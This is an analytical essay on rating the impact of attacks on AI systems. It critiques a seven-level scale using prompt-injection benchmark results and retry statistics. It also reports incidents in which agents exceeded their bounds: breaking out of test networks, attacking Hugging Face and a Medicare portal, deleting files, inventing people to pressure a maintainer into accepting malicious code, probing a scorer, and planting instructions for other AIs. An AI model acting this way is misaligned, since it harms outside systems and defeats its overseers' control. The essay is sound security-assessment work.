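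Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested agents that browse the web in *WASP*. They objected that AgentDojo only simulates the use of tools, which is true, although its tools do change the simulated accounts. The agents in *WASP* worked on realistic copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker could do only what an ordinary user of those sites can, such as post a comment. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project, gaining access to it and changing the email address on the user's account. Combining each goal with two user tasks and two forms of injection gave 84 tests.

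Evtimov and colleagues also measured whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker did not achieve their goal. An AI model judged this from the agent's reasoning and actions, so it is less dependable than the other two measures, which applied fixed rules to the site's final state. The table gives four of their 13 results.

| Agent | Diverted from the user's task | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
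|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading page text, with a defensive system prompt | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to give web content low priority | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no added defence | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1, trained to give web content low priority | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of disruption without control. The attacker achieved none of the 84 goals, but the agent completed fewer than a third of the user's tasks. It is uncertain how many of those failures the injections caused, because Evtimov and colleagues used a different set of tasks to measure performance without an attack.

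The results for o1 show why diversion needs its own measure. The percentages correspond to 72 diverted runs and 59 completed user tasks out of 84, so in at least 47 runs the agent was diverted and still completed the user's task. Some of those runs may have done no damage. In others, the agent may have done what both the user and the attacker wanted, and a user who saw the finished task would have had no reason to investigate.

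Evtimov and colleagues then examined one set of GPT-4o runs by hand. In nearly half, the agent's first step after reading the injection helped the attacker. Some agents later returned to the user's task. Others got lost and clicked on irrelevant parts of the page, even while still reasoning about the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". A lost agent might be at Level 2 if it only wastes time, or Level 4 if its stray clicks change something. If the owner replaces the model with a more capable one that is just as easy to divert, the same weakness could rise to Level 5 or higher.

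Some evidence suggests that this happens. The o1 agent had the highest rates of both diversion and completion, but it ran in different software from some of the other agents. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they too thought that attacks on weaker models often failed because those models could not carry out the attacker's task.

The models in both experiments are now old. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had published 78 model reports by early December 2026 and includes prompt injection among its benchmarks. According to iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The low figure for a capable model suggests that developers no longer depend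 only on models being too incompetent to carry out an attacker's instructions. But a success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent ignored the injection or tried to follow it and failed.

An attack's success rate also depends on the setting as much as on the model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that injections succeeded in an average of 25% of tasks across six models, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, and that small changes to the interface or context could double the rate. The bank might raise or lower its own rate just by redesigning the page where its agent reads documents.

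In one Gray Swan competition, the attacker also had to control what the user learned. According to Gray Swan's account of the results, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. If an agent transferred the money and then told the user, the attack would fail under this rule but succeed in AgentDojo. Success rates from different tests are comparable only when the attacker had to achieve the same thing in each.

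### Attacks that work only sometimes

Participants in that competition made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. But attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

The same data can sound mild or alarming depending on whether successful attacks are counted per chat or per agent. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that attackers broke the rules of 50 agents from 10 developers in about 4% of chats, but eventually succeeded against every agent.

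Attempts are seldom independent, however, and the calculation can be badly wrong in either direction. In a constructed case, one agent fails in 0.3% of attempts and another in 5.7%, for an average of 3%. After 100 independent attempts on each, the chance of at least one successful attack is about 26% for the first agent and over 99% for the second. These average to 63%, well below the 95% calculated from the average failure rate. In the extreme case, an attack might always work on 3% of documents and never on the rest, so repeating it on the same document would achieve nothing.

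An attacker's skill also matters. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million single-message attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, almost anyone who persisted would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did, about a quarter. Many of the others may have stopped after a few messages. It is also likely that a minority of skilled attackers found methods that worked and reused them, which raised their success rate far above 2.8% and left the typical participant's far below it. The competitions collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so the 2.8% figure may not describe hijacked agents alone.

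The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect an attack's success rate. In the November competition, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break, at 11.4% per attempt. Its 94.3% rate for prompt injection allows 15 attacks, and 15 independent attempts at 11.4% would succeed at least once about 84% of the time. The two tests are different, so the figures need not agree, but most of the gap between them comes from the number of attempts. GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, had a rate of 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would need about 1,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success, which is feasible against a public web form that doesn't limit the number of messages.

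Developers report prompt-injection results in different ways. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four companies had issued by mid-2026, and a customer could not have used those documents to compare the companies. Anthropic gave results for different numbers of attempts, including 1, 10 and 100 on one benchmark and 1 and 200 for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score from a test with known attacks. Google had published no prompt-injection result for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on AgentDojo.

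Chance can affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the attacker changes nothing. Pangea, an AI security company, ran a public challenge in 2025 with nearly 330,000 attempts, and BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a failed attempt could later succeed with identical content. Pangea sells protection against such attacks, but the claim is plausible because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Testers can suppress most of this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did when running AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers. This makes the models easier to compare and the results easier to repeat, but a weakness that appears in one run out of 50 at normal settings may not appear at all.

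### The worst level or a distribution

If the same attack leaves a system at Level 1 on most attempts and at Level 5 on a few, the assessor can record the worst level reached or report how often the system reached each level. Recording the worst level is simpler and fits existing practice, since a CVSS base score also assumes a reasonable worst case. It suits harm that the owner cannot undo, such as an emptied account, because one successful attack is enough to cause the loss even if 97 others fail.

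The worst level a tester records depends on how many attempts they make. If an attack has a 3% chance of success per attempt, a tester who makes 10 independent attempts will see a success only about 26% of the time and will usually record Level 1, while a tester who makes 100 will usually record Level 5 for the same weakness. Even 100 failures in a row don't rule out such an attack, because about one in 20 tests of that length would produce them. For systems that behave partly at random, a "worst level" is therefore almost uninformative without the number of attempts.

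Another constructed example shows what a distribution adds. An agent at the bank sends each applicant one of several hundred standard letters. Testers try two weaknesses 1,000 times each. They record Level 1 when the right letter goes out on time, Level 2 when it goes out late, Level 4 when the agent sends a wrong letter that the attacker did not choose, and Level 5 when it sends the letter the attacker named.

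| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness A | 970 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Weakness B | 200 | 100 | 700 | 0 |

Judged by the worst level reached, A is more serious than B. That ranking is correct for a fraudster who needs one particular letter, such as a confirmation that a debt is paid, because A produces it after about 33 attempts on average and B may never do so. But B causes the wrong letter to go out in 70% of cases, so a bank worried about its ordinary customers would want to repair B first. The testers should not average the levels, which would give 1.12 for A and 3.2 for B. The scale is ordinal, so the levels are ranked but have no fixed distances between them, and these averages have no clear meaning. The share of attempts that reached each level or a higher one gives the same information without that problem.

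When a system has only two outcomes, such as approving or denying a loan, one result that matches the attacker's request may be a coincidence, so a tester can't assign Level 5 to a single attempt. The tester has to run a group of attempts, as in the control test, and assign the level to the group.

A distribution also depends on which attacks the testers include. Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco, tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks that continued over several turns. The two methods ranked the models differently and revealed different failures. Cisco has a commercial interest in AI security, but it is right that a model may refuse a request once and then comply when someone persists, which single-prompt tests would miss.

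The RAND report recommends developing methods that reflect stochastic exploitation, which is exploitation whose result varies by chance, including randomised simulations and large-scale behavioural tests. Alhajjar and colleagues also recommend adversarial prompting, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Testing on this scale is a reason to report the full distribution of results, because testers who have run a system thousands of times would lose information by keeping only the worst result. They could still state the worst level along with its frequency, for example "Level 5 in 30 of 1,000 attempts, by attackers who could see the results and adapt".

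Analysts don't always have to do the extra work themselves. When fixed rules can check the system's final state, as in AgentDojo, a computer can count how often attacks achieved the attacker's goal, and running more attempts mainly takes more computing time. Partial successes and stray actions are harder to count automatically because someone has to decide in advance what the attacker asked for and which other changes matter.

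## What counts as acting outside the system's bounds?

An undirected action is Level 4 if it stays within the system's bounds and Level 6 if it goes outside them, and a directed action is Level 5 or Level 7 on the same basis. Pispa and Halunen never define "bounds". In different passages they refer to the original design, the system's parameters, its regular operating environment and the actions people would normally expect from it. These descriptions all set the same limits for the bank's loan model, because it can only approve or reject loans and its designer wanted nothing else from it, but they set different limits for an agent that can run commands on a computer.

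### Three readings

On a technical reading, an attack goes out of bounds when it reaches something the system itself had no access to. Pispa and Halunen seem to have this in mind when they describe an attacker breaking out of the AI system and corrupting a connected database. But they don't say whether the system already had permission to change that database. If it did, the attack stayed within bounds on this reading. One could instead draw the bounds around the AI component itself, so that a connected database is always outside them. Then almost everything an agent does through its tools would be out of bounds, including sending an email its user asked for.

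"Bounds" must mean something different for the robot that exceeds its joint limits, because its arm is part of the system. Here the word means the operating envelope, the range within which the system normally works.

On the third reading, the system's bounds are set by what the people responsible for it have authorised it to do. The paper's examples support this reading least, though one Level 7 example, an attacker who can disable all the safety systems, fits it well. The reading also fits the scale's overall aim of measuring how far a system departs from its creator's original intention.

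### One attack under each reading

Suppose a developer at the bank asks a coding agent to fix an error on the loan website. One of the files the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, which makes it copy the bank's source code to the attacker's server. The agent runs under the developer's account, which can already read the code and connect to the internet. The attacker chose what to copy and where to send it, so the action is directed and must be Level 5 or Level 7.

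The incident is at Level 5 on the technical reading, because the agent used only access it already had, but at Level 7 on the authorisation reading, because the bank wanted its website repaired and never agreed to have its code sent to a stranger.

The operating envelope does not firmly settle whether this transfer is out of bounds. Coding agents transfer files all day, so a broad description of normal behaviour would include it, while a narrow one, such as "sends code only to the bank's own servers", would exclude it. A robot's manufacturer can state a joint limit in degrees, but a command line has no comparable natural limit. Pispa and Halunen's Level 7 example, installing software on the host machine, has the same weakness, because this would be alarming in a loan model but a coding agent may do it several times a day.

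The authorisation reading has to apply to kinds of action, not individual actions. Otherwise Level 5 would be empty, since the bank never authorised the approval of a fraudster's loan. The bank did authorise its model to approve loans, so a fraudulent approval is a bad instance of a permitted kind and stays at Level 5. Assessors can still disagree about how finely to divide the kinds. The theft of the source code would be at Level 5 if the kind is "transferring files", but at Level 7 if it is "transferring files outside the bank".

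### Why wider permissions lower the level

The technical reading has an odd result when two organisations give the same agent different permissions. In a hypothetical example, two banks use the same coding agent, and an attacker uses it to delete a customer database, which neither bank has authorised the agent to do.

| | Bank A: confined agent | Bank B: agent with administrator access |
|---|---|---|
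| How the attack works | The agent breaks through an access control | The agent uses its own access |
| Damage | Database deleted | Database deleted |
| Technical reading | Level 7 | Level 5 |
| Authorisation reading | Level 7 | Level 7 |

Bank B gets the lower level, although it loses the same data and its attacker has less work to do. Bank A could even improve its rating by giving its agent administrator access.

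The technical reading has some merit because it shows engineers whether an access control failed, which they need to know before they can repair anything. CVSS draws a related distinction between attacks that affect only the vulnerable system and attacks that also affect others. Pispa and Halunen also never claimed that a higher level means greater severity. But a system's rating on a scale of departure from the original design should not improve when an operator removes a safeguard, particularly as OWASP counts excessive permissions as a problem in themselves.

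### Using the assigned task as the boundary

One possible fix is to count an agent as out of bounds when it does something outside its assigned task. This removes the permissions problem. Both banks asked for help with a website, so deleting the customer database is Level 7 in either case.

"Part of the task" can mean whatever helps to complete the task, or only what the person who set the task would accept as a way of doing it. In one case in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a user asked about the sizes of lakes and wanted a source for the answer. The model had worked out the answer with a program, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user. The upload helped to complete the task, though few users would have agreed to it.

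In a more serious case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had agents attack simulated computer networks in July 2026 and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence in trying to complete the task, so all of it would be within bounds under a test of helpfulness. Much of it would also be within bounds under the technical reading, since AISI had provided the internet access and stresses that no agent escaped the test environment.

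AISI nonetheless treated the actions as out of scope, and this seems right. OpenAI (2026), whose model took two of the 19 actions, describes the intended limit as the simulated network. The evaluators had written down only part of that limit. Their instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not explicitly say how the agents could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

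If the test is instead what the person who set the task would accept, the repair becomes the authorisation reading applied to a single task. This improves on the technical reading, but it makes the level depend on that one task. A vulnerability record has to remain useful after the task is finished, so it would need to refer to the range of tasks people normally give the product.

Another test shows that the bounds can't depend on what the agent believes. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for OpenAI, told models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. An assessor who went by the model's apparent understanding would call this in bounds, even though the model had attacked a real site.

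An operator can't, on its own, authorise actions that affect someone else's system. Irregular could not have authorised an attack on a stranger's website, and a bank can't authorise its agent to read another bank's files. The most workable definition is therefore that an action is in bounds only if the operator has authorised that kind of action and, where it affects someone else's system, that system's owner permits it too.

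Even this definition leaves some dangerous attacks at Level 5. If a hidden instruction gets the coding agent to add a security flaw to the website it is repairing, the agent has edited the website's code, which is a kind of action it is permitted to take. The flaw may later let the attacker into the whole bank. The level describes only what the agent did, so the severity rating would have to reflect that danger.

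### Writing the bounds down before an incident

After an incident, an operator has an incentive to recall its rules as stricter or looser than they were. A written statement of those rules from before the incident gives the assessor more reliable evidence.

Developers of self-driving vehicles already define a system's bounds in an operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Suppose the ODD covers motorways in dry weather, and an attacker gets the system to keep driving on a snowy village street. The car is out of bounds even if it only steers and brakes as usual. If the attacker makes it brake on a dry motorway, the conditions are within the ODD, which agrees with Pispa and Halunen's Level 5 example of a car that brakes on command.

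An ODD mostly lists conditions, while the limits that matter for an agent concern its actions. Operators can state these through tool permissions, which determine the files, accounts and network addresses an agent can use, and through approval rules, which say when a person must agree first. The bank's statement for its coding agent might look like this:

| Action | Can the agent do it? | Bank's written rule | Level if an attacker directs it |
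|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the website's code | Yes | Allowed | Level 5 |
| Install software from the bank's approved list | Yes | Allowed | Level 5 |
| Install other software | Yes | Only after an employee approves | Level 7 if nobody approved |
| Send code outside the bank | Yes | Forbidden | Level 7 |
| Read the customer database | No | Forbidden | Level 7 |

If someone at the bank later gives the agent access to the customer database, that changes the second column but not the level. To lower the level, the bank would have to change the written rule, which would leave a record of who decided it.

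The bank could still cheat by writing a rule such as "the agent may do anything useful". An assessor should give little weight to a rule that vague and fall back on the product's ordinary purpose. Noting whether the attack broke an access control, for example "Level 7, using existing permissions", would also help, because it keeps the useful part of the technical reading. Because each bank will write its own rules, a record shared by many organisations would have to use the vendor's default rules.

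An employee's approval should count only if the employee understood the request. If the agent asks to install "an update" and the employee agrees without knowing that an attacker supplied it, the employee has not authorised the attacker's software.

Permissions should also match the written rules as closely as the work allows, because a written rule can't block an action by itself. After its incident, AISI decided to add finer controls on network access and to require an active justification for internet access in each evaluation. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), similarly advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve the agents' actions.

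### Agents that left their bounds without an attacker

Nobody attacked the agents in AISI's test, or in a much larger incident that month during OpenAI's tests of how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and set up controls to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three outside researchers produced with access to OpenAI's records, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

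The permissions problem arose in the events leading up to the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents built an earlier message board in May using credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software packages. They exploited no vulnerability, so on the technical reading they were still within bounds, although OpenAI had never meant them to use the package service to talk to one another. Later that month, agents exploited a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. An assessor using the technical reading would have noticed a problem only then.

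In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the company's notice to the agency that runs the portal. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

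Such cases also occur in ordinary use. eSecurity Planet's *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API, Removes Waitlisted Member* describes an agent that found and exploited a weak access control at a gym while doing an everyday task. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry with a machine-written assessment, attributes the deletions to the model misreading instructions and permissions.

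The word "undirected" suits few of these cases. It implies that an attacker set the agents off, and it brings to mind the flailing robot, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work and waited for one another's signals. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. "Directed" would also mislead, because it implies that an attacker was in control, whereas OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

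Whether a vulnerability scale should cover these incidents depends on which system the assessor is rating. The agents exploited software flaws in Hugging Face and the Medicare portal much as a human intruder would, and security teams can record and score those flaws in the usual way. If the target is itself an AI system, the seven levels can apply, with the agent as the attacker. AISI found that one agent had tried to insert malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. An AI system that followed those instructions would be taking directed actions, even though no human wrote the instructions.

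The agent's own tendency to exceed its bounds is harder to grade. Pispa and Halunen's levels describe what an attacker gains by exploiting a weakness, and in these incidents nobody exploited the agent. A level would have to state how much control a nonexistent attacker had, and there would be no exploitability to rate alongside it. There is still a case for using the same scale, because the loss is the same with or without an attacker, and a bank that finds its database gone may not know for weeks whether one was involved. Pispa and Halunen also accept accidental causes, such as unrepresentative training data.

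It seems better to leave such incidents off the scale and to rate the underlying weakness only if someone could trigger it. The July attack on Hugging Face may have revealed such a weakness. According to OpenAI, one agent considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noted that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI acknowledges that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. If an outsider could post such messages and get agents to attack a target of the outsider's choice, that would be a Level 7 AI vulnerability, and the July incident would be good evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

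The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a case in which agents filled a German wiki fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI introduced its own reporting scheme in September 2026. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks, which sort cases by how much investigation they need before publication. The tracks don't show how far an agent went beyond its bounds or how much harm it did. These can differ widely. For example, the Medicare agent ran its own instructions on a government server, but the agency marked the incident's impact as "low".

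## Is the order of the levels right, and what do they leave out?

The levels form a single scale from 1 to 7, but the top four depend on both attacker control and bounds. Pispa and Halunen therefore had to decide which of the two matters more, and they don't explain their choice.

### Why Levels 5 and 6 have no natural order

Each of the top four levels is a pair (d, b), where d is 1 if the attacker directs the action and 0 if not, and b is 1 if the action is out of bounds and 0 if not.

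| | Within bounds (b = 0) | Out of bounds (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Undirected (d = 0) | Level 4 | Level 6 |
| Directed (d = 1) | Level 5 | Level 7 |

One pair ranks above another if it is higher on one count and at least as high on the other. This rule settles five of the six possible comparisons, with Level 4 at the bottom and Level 7 at the top. It can't rank Level 5 against Level 6 because each is higher on one count, so ordering them requires giving one count priority. The printed order gives priority to bounds and amounts to the formula level = 4 + d + 2b. Giving priority to control instead, with 4 + 2d + b, would swap Levels 5 and 6.

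Suppose one attacker can choose which loans the bank's system approves, which is Level 5. Another can scramble a connected log of web page load times but can't choose which entries change. If the log lies outside the system's bounds, this is Level 6. The second attack gets the higher level even though it only takes up a technician's afternoon, while the first attacker can take out one loan after another and never repay them.

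Swapping the two levels would not solve the problem, because the printed order would be right if the Level 5 attacker could only choose between two nearly identical letter templates and the Level 6 attack scrambled the customer database. The log example also casts doubt on the rule's comparison with Level 4. Losing the log ranks above Level 4, where the loan system misjudges applications at random, but most banks would rather lose the log. The rule is reliable only when the actions are otherwise alike.

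There is a reasonable case for putting bounds first. While the loan system stays within its bounds, the bank can work out the worst outcome in advance because it knows the largest loan the system can approve. Once an attack gets outside those bounds, the worst outcome depends on what it reaches. This difference matters to an assessor who doesn't yet know what is connected to the system, but much less to one who knows that an attack can reach only a log.

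*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that would reverse the order in the log example. The method, SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), helps organisations decide how soon to act on a vulnerability instead of giving it a score. One of its inputs, technical impact, is either partial or total. It is total if, for example, the attacker can trigger every action the affected component can perform. An attacker who can get any loan approved or rejected meets that condition, whereas random damage to a log would probably count as partial.

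### When stopping is the safer failure

Level 3 ranks below Level 4, so a system that stops gets a lower level than one that acts erratically. This order suits the loan system. If it stops, applicants wait while employees take over, but if it misjudges applications, the bank lends money it may never get back. A factory robot is also usually safer standing still than moving unpredictably.

The order can be wrong for a system that people depend on from minute to minute. Spring and colleagues discuss insulin pumps, which regulate blood glucose in people with diabetes. Minor misregulation causes confusion or difficulty concentrating, while severe misregulation can cause unconsciousness within minutes and death within hours. Suppose an AI system sets the dose. An attack that makes the doses slightly erratic would be at Level 4 and one that stops the system at Level 3, although the patient might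 be far more likely to survive the erratic doses.

SSVC treats denial of service as a form of limited control, so these two failures would normally get the same technical impact rating, partial. The analyst considers the danger to people separately.

### The disabled collision-avoidance system

Pispa and Halunen accept that disabled collision avoidance, at Level 3, can be much more severe than some control of the infotainment system, at Level 7. The two are four levels apart on a seven-level scale, so a small adjustment would not fix the mismatch between level and severity.

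So nobody can rank vulnerabilities in different systems by level alone, even roughly. The order can also fail within a single system, because its functions may differ in importance, as the loans and the log show. A level only describes how much function the attack removed, how much control it gave the attacker and whether it crossed the system's bounds.

SSVC's pilot study found a similar divergence in real vulnerabilities. A flaw in an insulin pump could make it deliver insulin that nobody had requested. Its technical impact was partial, and its CVSS base score was 5.3, or medium. SSVC nonetheless recommended a repair ahead of the usual update cycle, largely because the flaw could kill. Another vulnerability had total technical impact and a score of 8.8, but it could wait for a scheduled update. Safety explains only part of the difference, because a method of attacking the pump was already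 well known, while the analysts had found no public exploit for the other flaw.

Telling people that the level is not a severity may do little to stop them from using it as one. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute complained that too many organisations use CVSS base scores to assess their risk. FIRST advises against using the base score alone to set priorities, but according to Spring and colleagues, the US government and the payment card industry had both required that practice.

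### Leaks from a system that performs correctly

The largest omission is disclosure. None of the seven levels mentions information leaving the system. Suppose an attacker studies the loan model's answers and works out that a named past customer defaulted. Every answer was correct and on time, so the model has performed correctly and the impact is Level 1.

Theft of the model itself can also count as only Level 1. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) note in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that in special cases an attacker can reproduce a model almost exactly just by sending it queries, and that attacks are generally easier for someone who knows more about the model. Such a Level 1 leak could make a Level 5 attack possible, because a fraudster with a copy of the bank's model could test job descriptions on it in private until one reliably won approval.

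Leaks make up a large share of the known attacks on machine learning. The same paper reproduces a list of 11 deliberate attacks from a project led by Microsoft and Harvard, and four of them leak information: membership inference; model inversion, which reconstructs private data from a model's behaviour; model stealing, which produces a copy of the model; and an attack in which a malicious provider of machine-learning services recovers a customer's training data.

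Pispa and Halunen mention two kinds of inversion as common deployment vulnerabilities, but neither of the published attacks they rated is a leak, so they never had to assign a level to a leak.

Some leaks reach the higher levels. When a prompt injection makes an agent send out files, as in the 2025 EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assessor can rate the sending as a directed action. A chat assistant that repeats a customer's details to a stranger is harder to rate, because one assessor might call the reply a directed action and another might call it a correct answer to the wrong person.

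Pispa and Halunen could reply that the three stages of their evaluation should be read together, because the privacy attribute would record a leak even when the level does not. The complete rating for the leak about the past customer would be "deployment; privacy; Level 1", and nobody who read it in full would think the attack was harmless.

This answers the charge that the taxonomy ignores leaks, but it doesn't provide a way to grade them, because an attribute is either on the list or not. An attack showing that a single handwritten digit was in a public training set could get the same rating as one that reveals the finances of every past borrower. The level adds the missing detail for accuracy, because it distinguishes slightly noisier predictions from decisions the attacker chooses, but it often adds nothing for privacy. It may even mislead readers, because sorting a database by level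 will put the leaked finances at the bottom, among the vulnerabilities with little or no effect.

SSVC counts total disclosure of a system's information as total technical impact, the same value it gives to total control.

### Duration, recovery, reach and detection

The levels also leave out how long an effect lasts. Spring and colleagues report that minor misregulation of blood glucose over a long time can lead to blindness. A dosing system that stays at Level 2 for years could therefore do far more harm than one that stays at Level 3 for ten minutes.

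The levels also don't show whether the owner can undo the damage. The bank can restore a scrambled log from a backup and may be able to stop a fraudulent loan before paying it out, but it can't take back a customer's financial details once a stranger has seen them. The levels don't account for the number of people affected either, so an attack that gets one loan approved and an attack that gets 50,000 applicants rejected are both at Level 5.

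Detection affects several of these factors. In the insulin pump example, Spring and colleagues chose the safety rating "hazardous" because they assumed the hospital could tell when a pump was malfunctioning. Without such monitoring, the attack could continue unnoticed, and the rating could be "catastrophic". Detection also helps explain why Level 4 is often worse than Level 3 for a bank. Employees notice within minutes that the loan system has stopped, but they may not notice a few extra bad approvals until borrowers miss their payments.

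An attacker can even target detection while leaving the model alone. In the 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues describe an attack on the data an organisation uses to check its model. The attack makes the model seem to be getting worse, so the organisation wastes time and money retraining it. The model has performed correctly throughout, and an assessor would have to choose between Level 1 for its behaviour and Level 2 for the extra computing costs.

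The level already reflects whether an employee catches every error in time. This weakens one defence of these omissions, which is that they depend on who uses the system, while the level is supposed to describe what the attack does to it. If the employee catches the errors a week later, the level stays the same, although the bank may then recover most of the money.

CVSS has added some of this information as optional supplemental metrics. Those in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) include safety, recovery and value density, which is how much an attacker gains control of through a single exploit. No supplemental metric specifically covers duration or detection.

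### Why levels should not be averaged or multiplied

Averaging the levels to get a single severity score can produce nonsense. For example, a vulnerability at Level 4 and another at Level 6 average to Level 5, the level at which the attacker can direct the system's actions, even though neither vulnerability allows that.

Another problem with multiplication is that the result depends on where the numbering starts. Suppose a bank multiplies the level by an exploitability score from 1 (hard) to 3 (easy). Because of the numbering fault in the original paper, the bank could reasonably number the levels from one or from zero.

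| Vulnerability | Level | Exploitability | Product counting from one | Product counting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses which loans the system approves | Level 5 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Attacker slows the system down | Level 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The bank ranks the slowdown first if it counts from one and the loan fraud first if it counts from zero, even though the vulnerabilities are the same. Counting from zero would also give every Level 1 vulnerability a product of zero, even one that let anyone leak all the training data.

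CVSS has attracted the same criticism, because analysts choose categories such as "low" and "high" and a formula turns them into a number. *Towards Improving CVSS*, a 2018 white paper from the Software Engineering Institute, argued against this. *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a mailing-list post about the paper, describes CVSS as a faulty way of squeezing complex qualitative data onto a number line. In their later SSVC report, Spring and colleagues repeat the criticism that the people responsible for the standard had not justified the formula, either formally or empirically.

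Evidence published since then partly answers this criticism. Spring, who had criticised the formula, worked with Mell and colleagues on *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022), which compared version 3 scores with the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, on a scale of 0 to 10. The formula therefore matches its maintainers' judgement fairly well, but the study doesn't show that their judgement is right. For version 4, FIRST had experts compare vulnerabilities and used the results to rank 270 groups of vulnerabilities.

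Numbers for the seven levels would need similar support. Experts would have to compare many pairs of AI vulnerabilities, and someone would have to check the numbers against their answers. Nobody appears to have tried this. CERT/CC, the institute's coordination centre for vulnerability reports, writes in *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* that numerical measures become more useful when the data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure. CERT/CC thinks vulnerability management does not yet meet either condition. AI vulnerabilities are even further from meeting them because their public records are thin.

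### Two ways to repair the scale

The smaller repair keeps the seven levels and adds a separate grade for disclosure. It could use the same idea of control as the rest of the scale:

- D0: the attacker learns nothing confidential.
- D1: the attacker learns something but can't choose what.
- D2: the attacker can choose which person or record to learn about.
- D3: the attacker gets nearly all the training data or a working copy of the model.

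The leak about the past customer would then be "Level 1, D2". Disclosure needs its own grade because an eighth level for leaks would have to rank above or below a system that has stopped, and which is worse depends on the data and the system. A separate grade wouldn't show how sensitive the information is, so a working copy of a toy model would still be D3. It also wouldn't change the order of Levels 3 to 6.

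The other fix replaces the single number with a profile that lists the facts separately. The table shows such profiles for the cases above.

| Case | Current level | Normal function | Unintended actions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance disabled | Level 3 | Stopped | None | D0 |
| Some control of the infotainment system | Level 7 | Continues | Directed, out of bounds | D0 |
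| Attacker chooses which loans the system approves | Level 5 | Continues for other applicants | Directed, within bounds | D0 |
| Minor log scrambled | Level 6 | Continues | Undirected, out of bounds | D0 |
| Past customer's default revealed | Level 1 | Continues | None | D2 |

A profile doesn't require ranking Levels 5 and 6, and it can describe an attack with several effects. If an attacker took over the infotainment system and also disabled collision avoidance, a single rating of "Level 7" would leave out the more dangerous effect.

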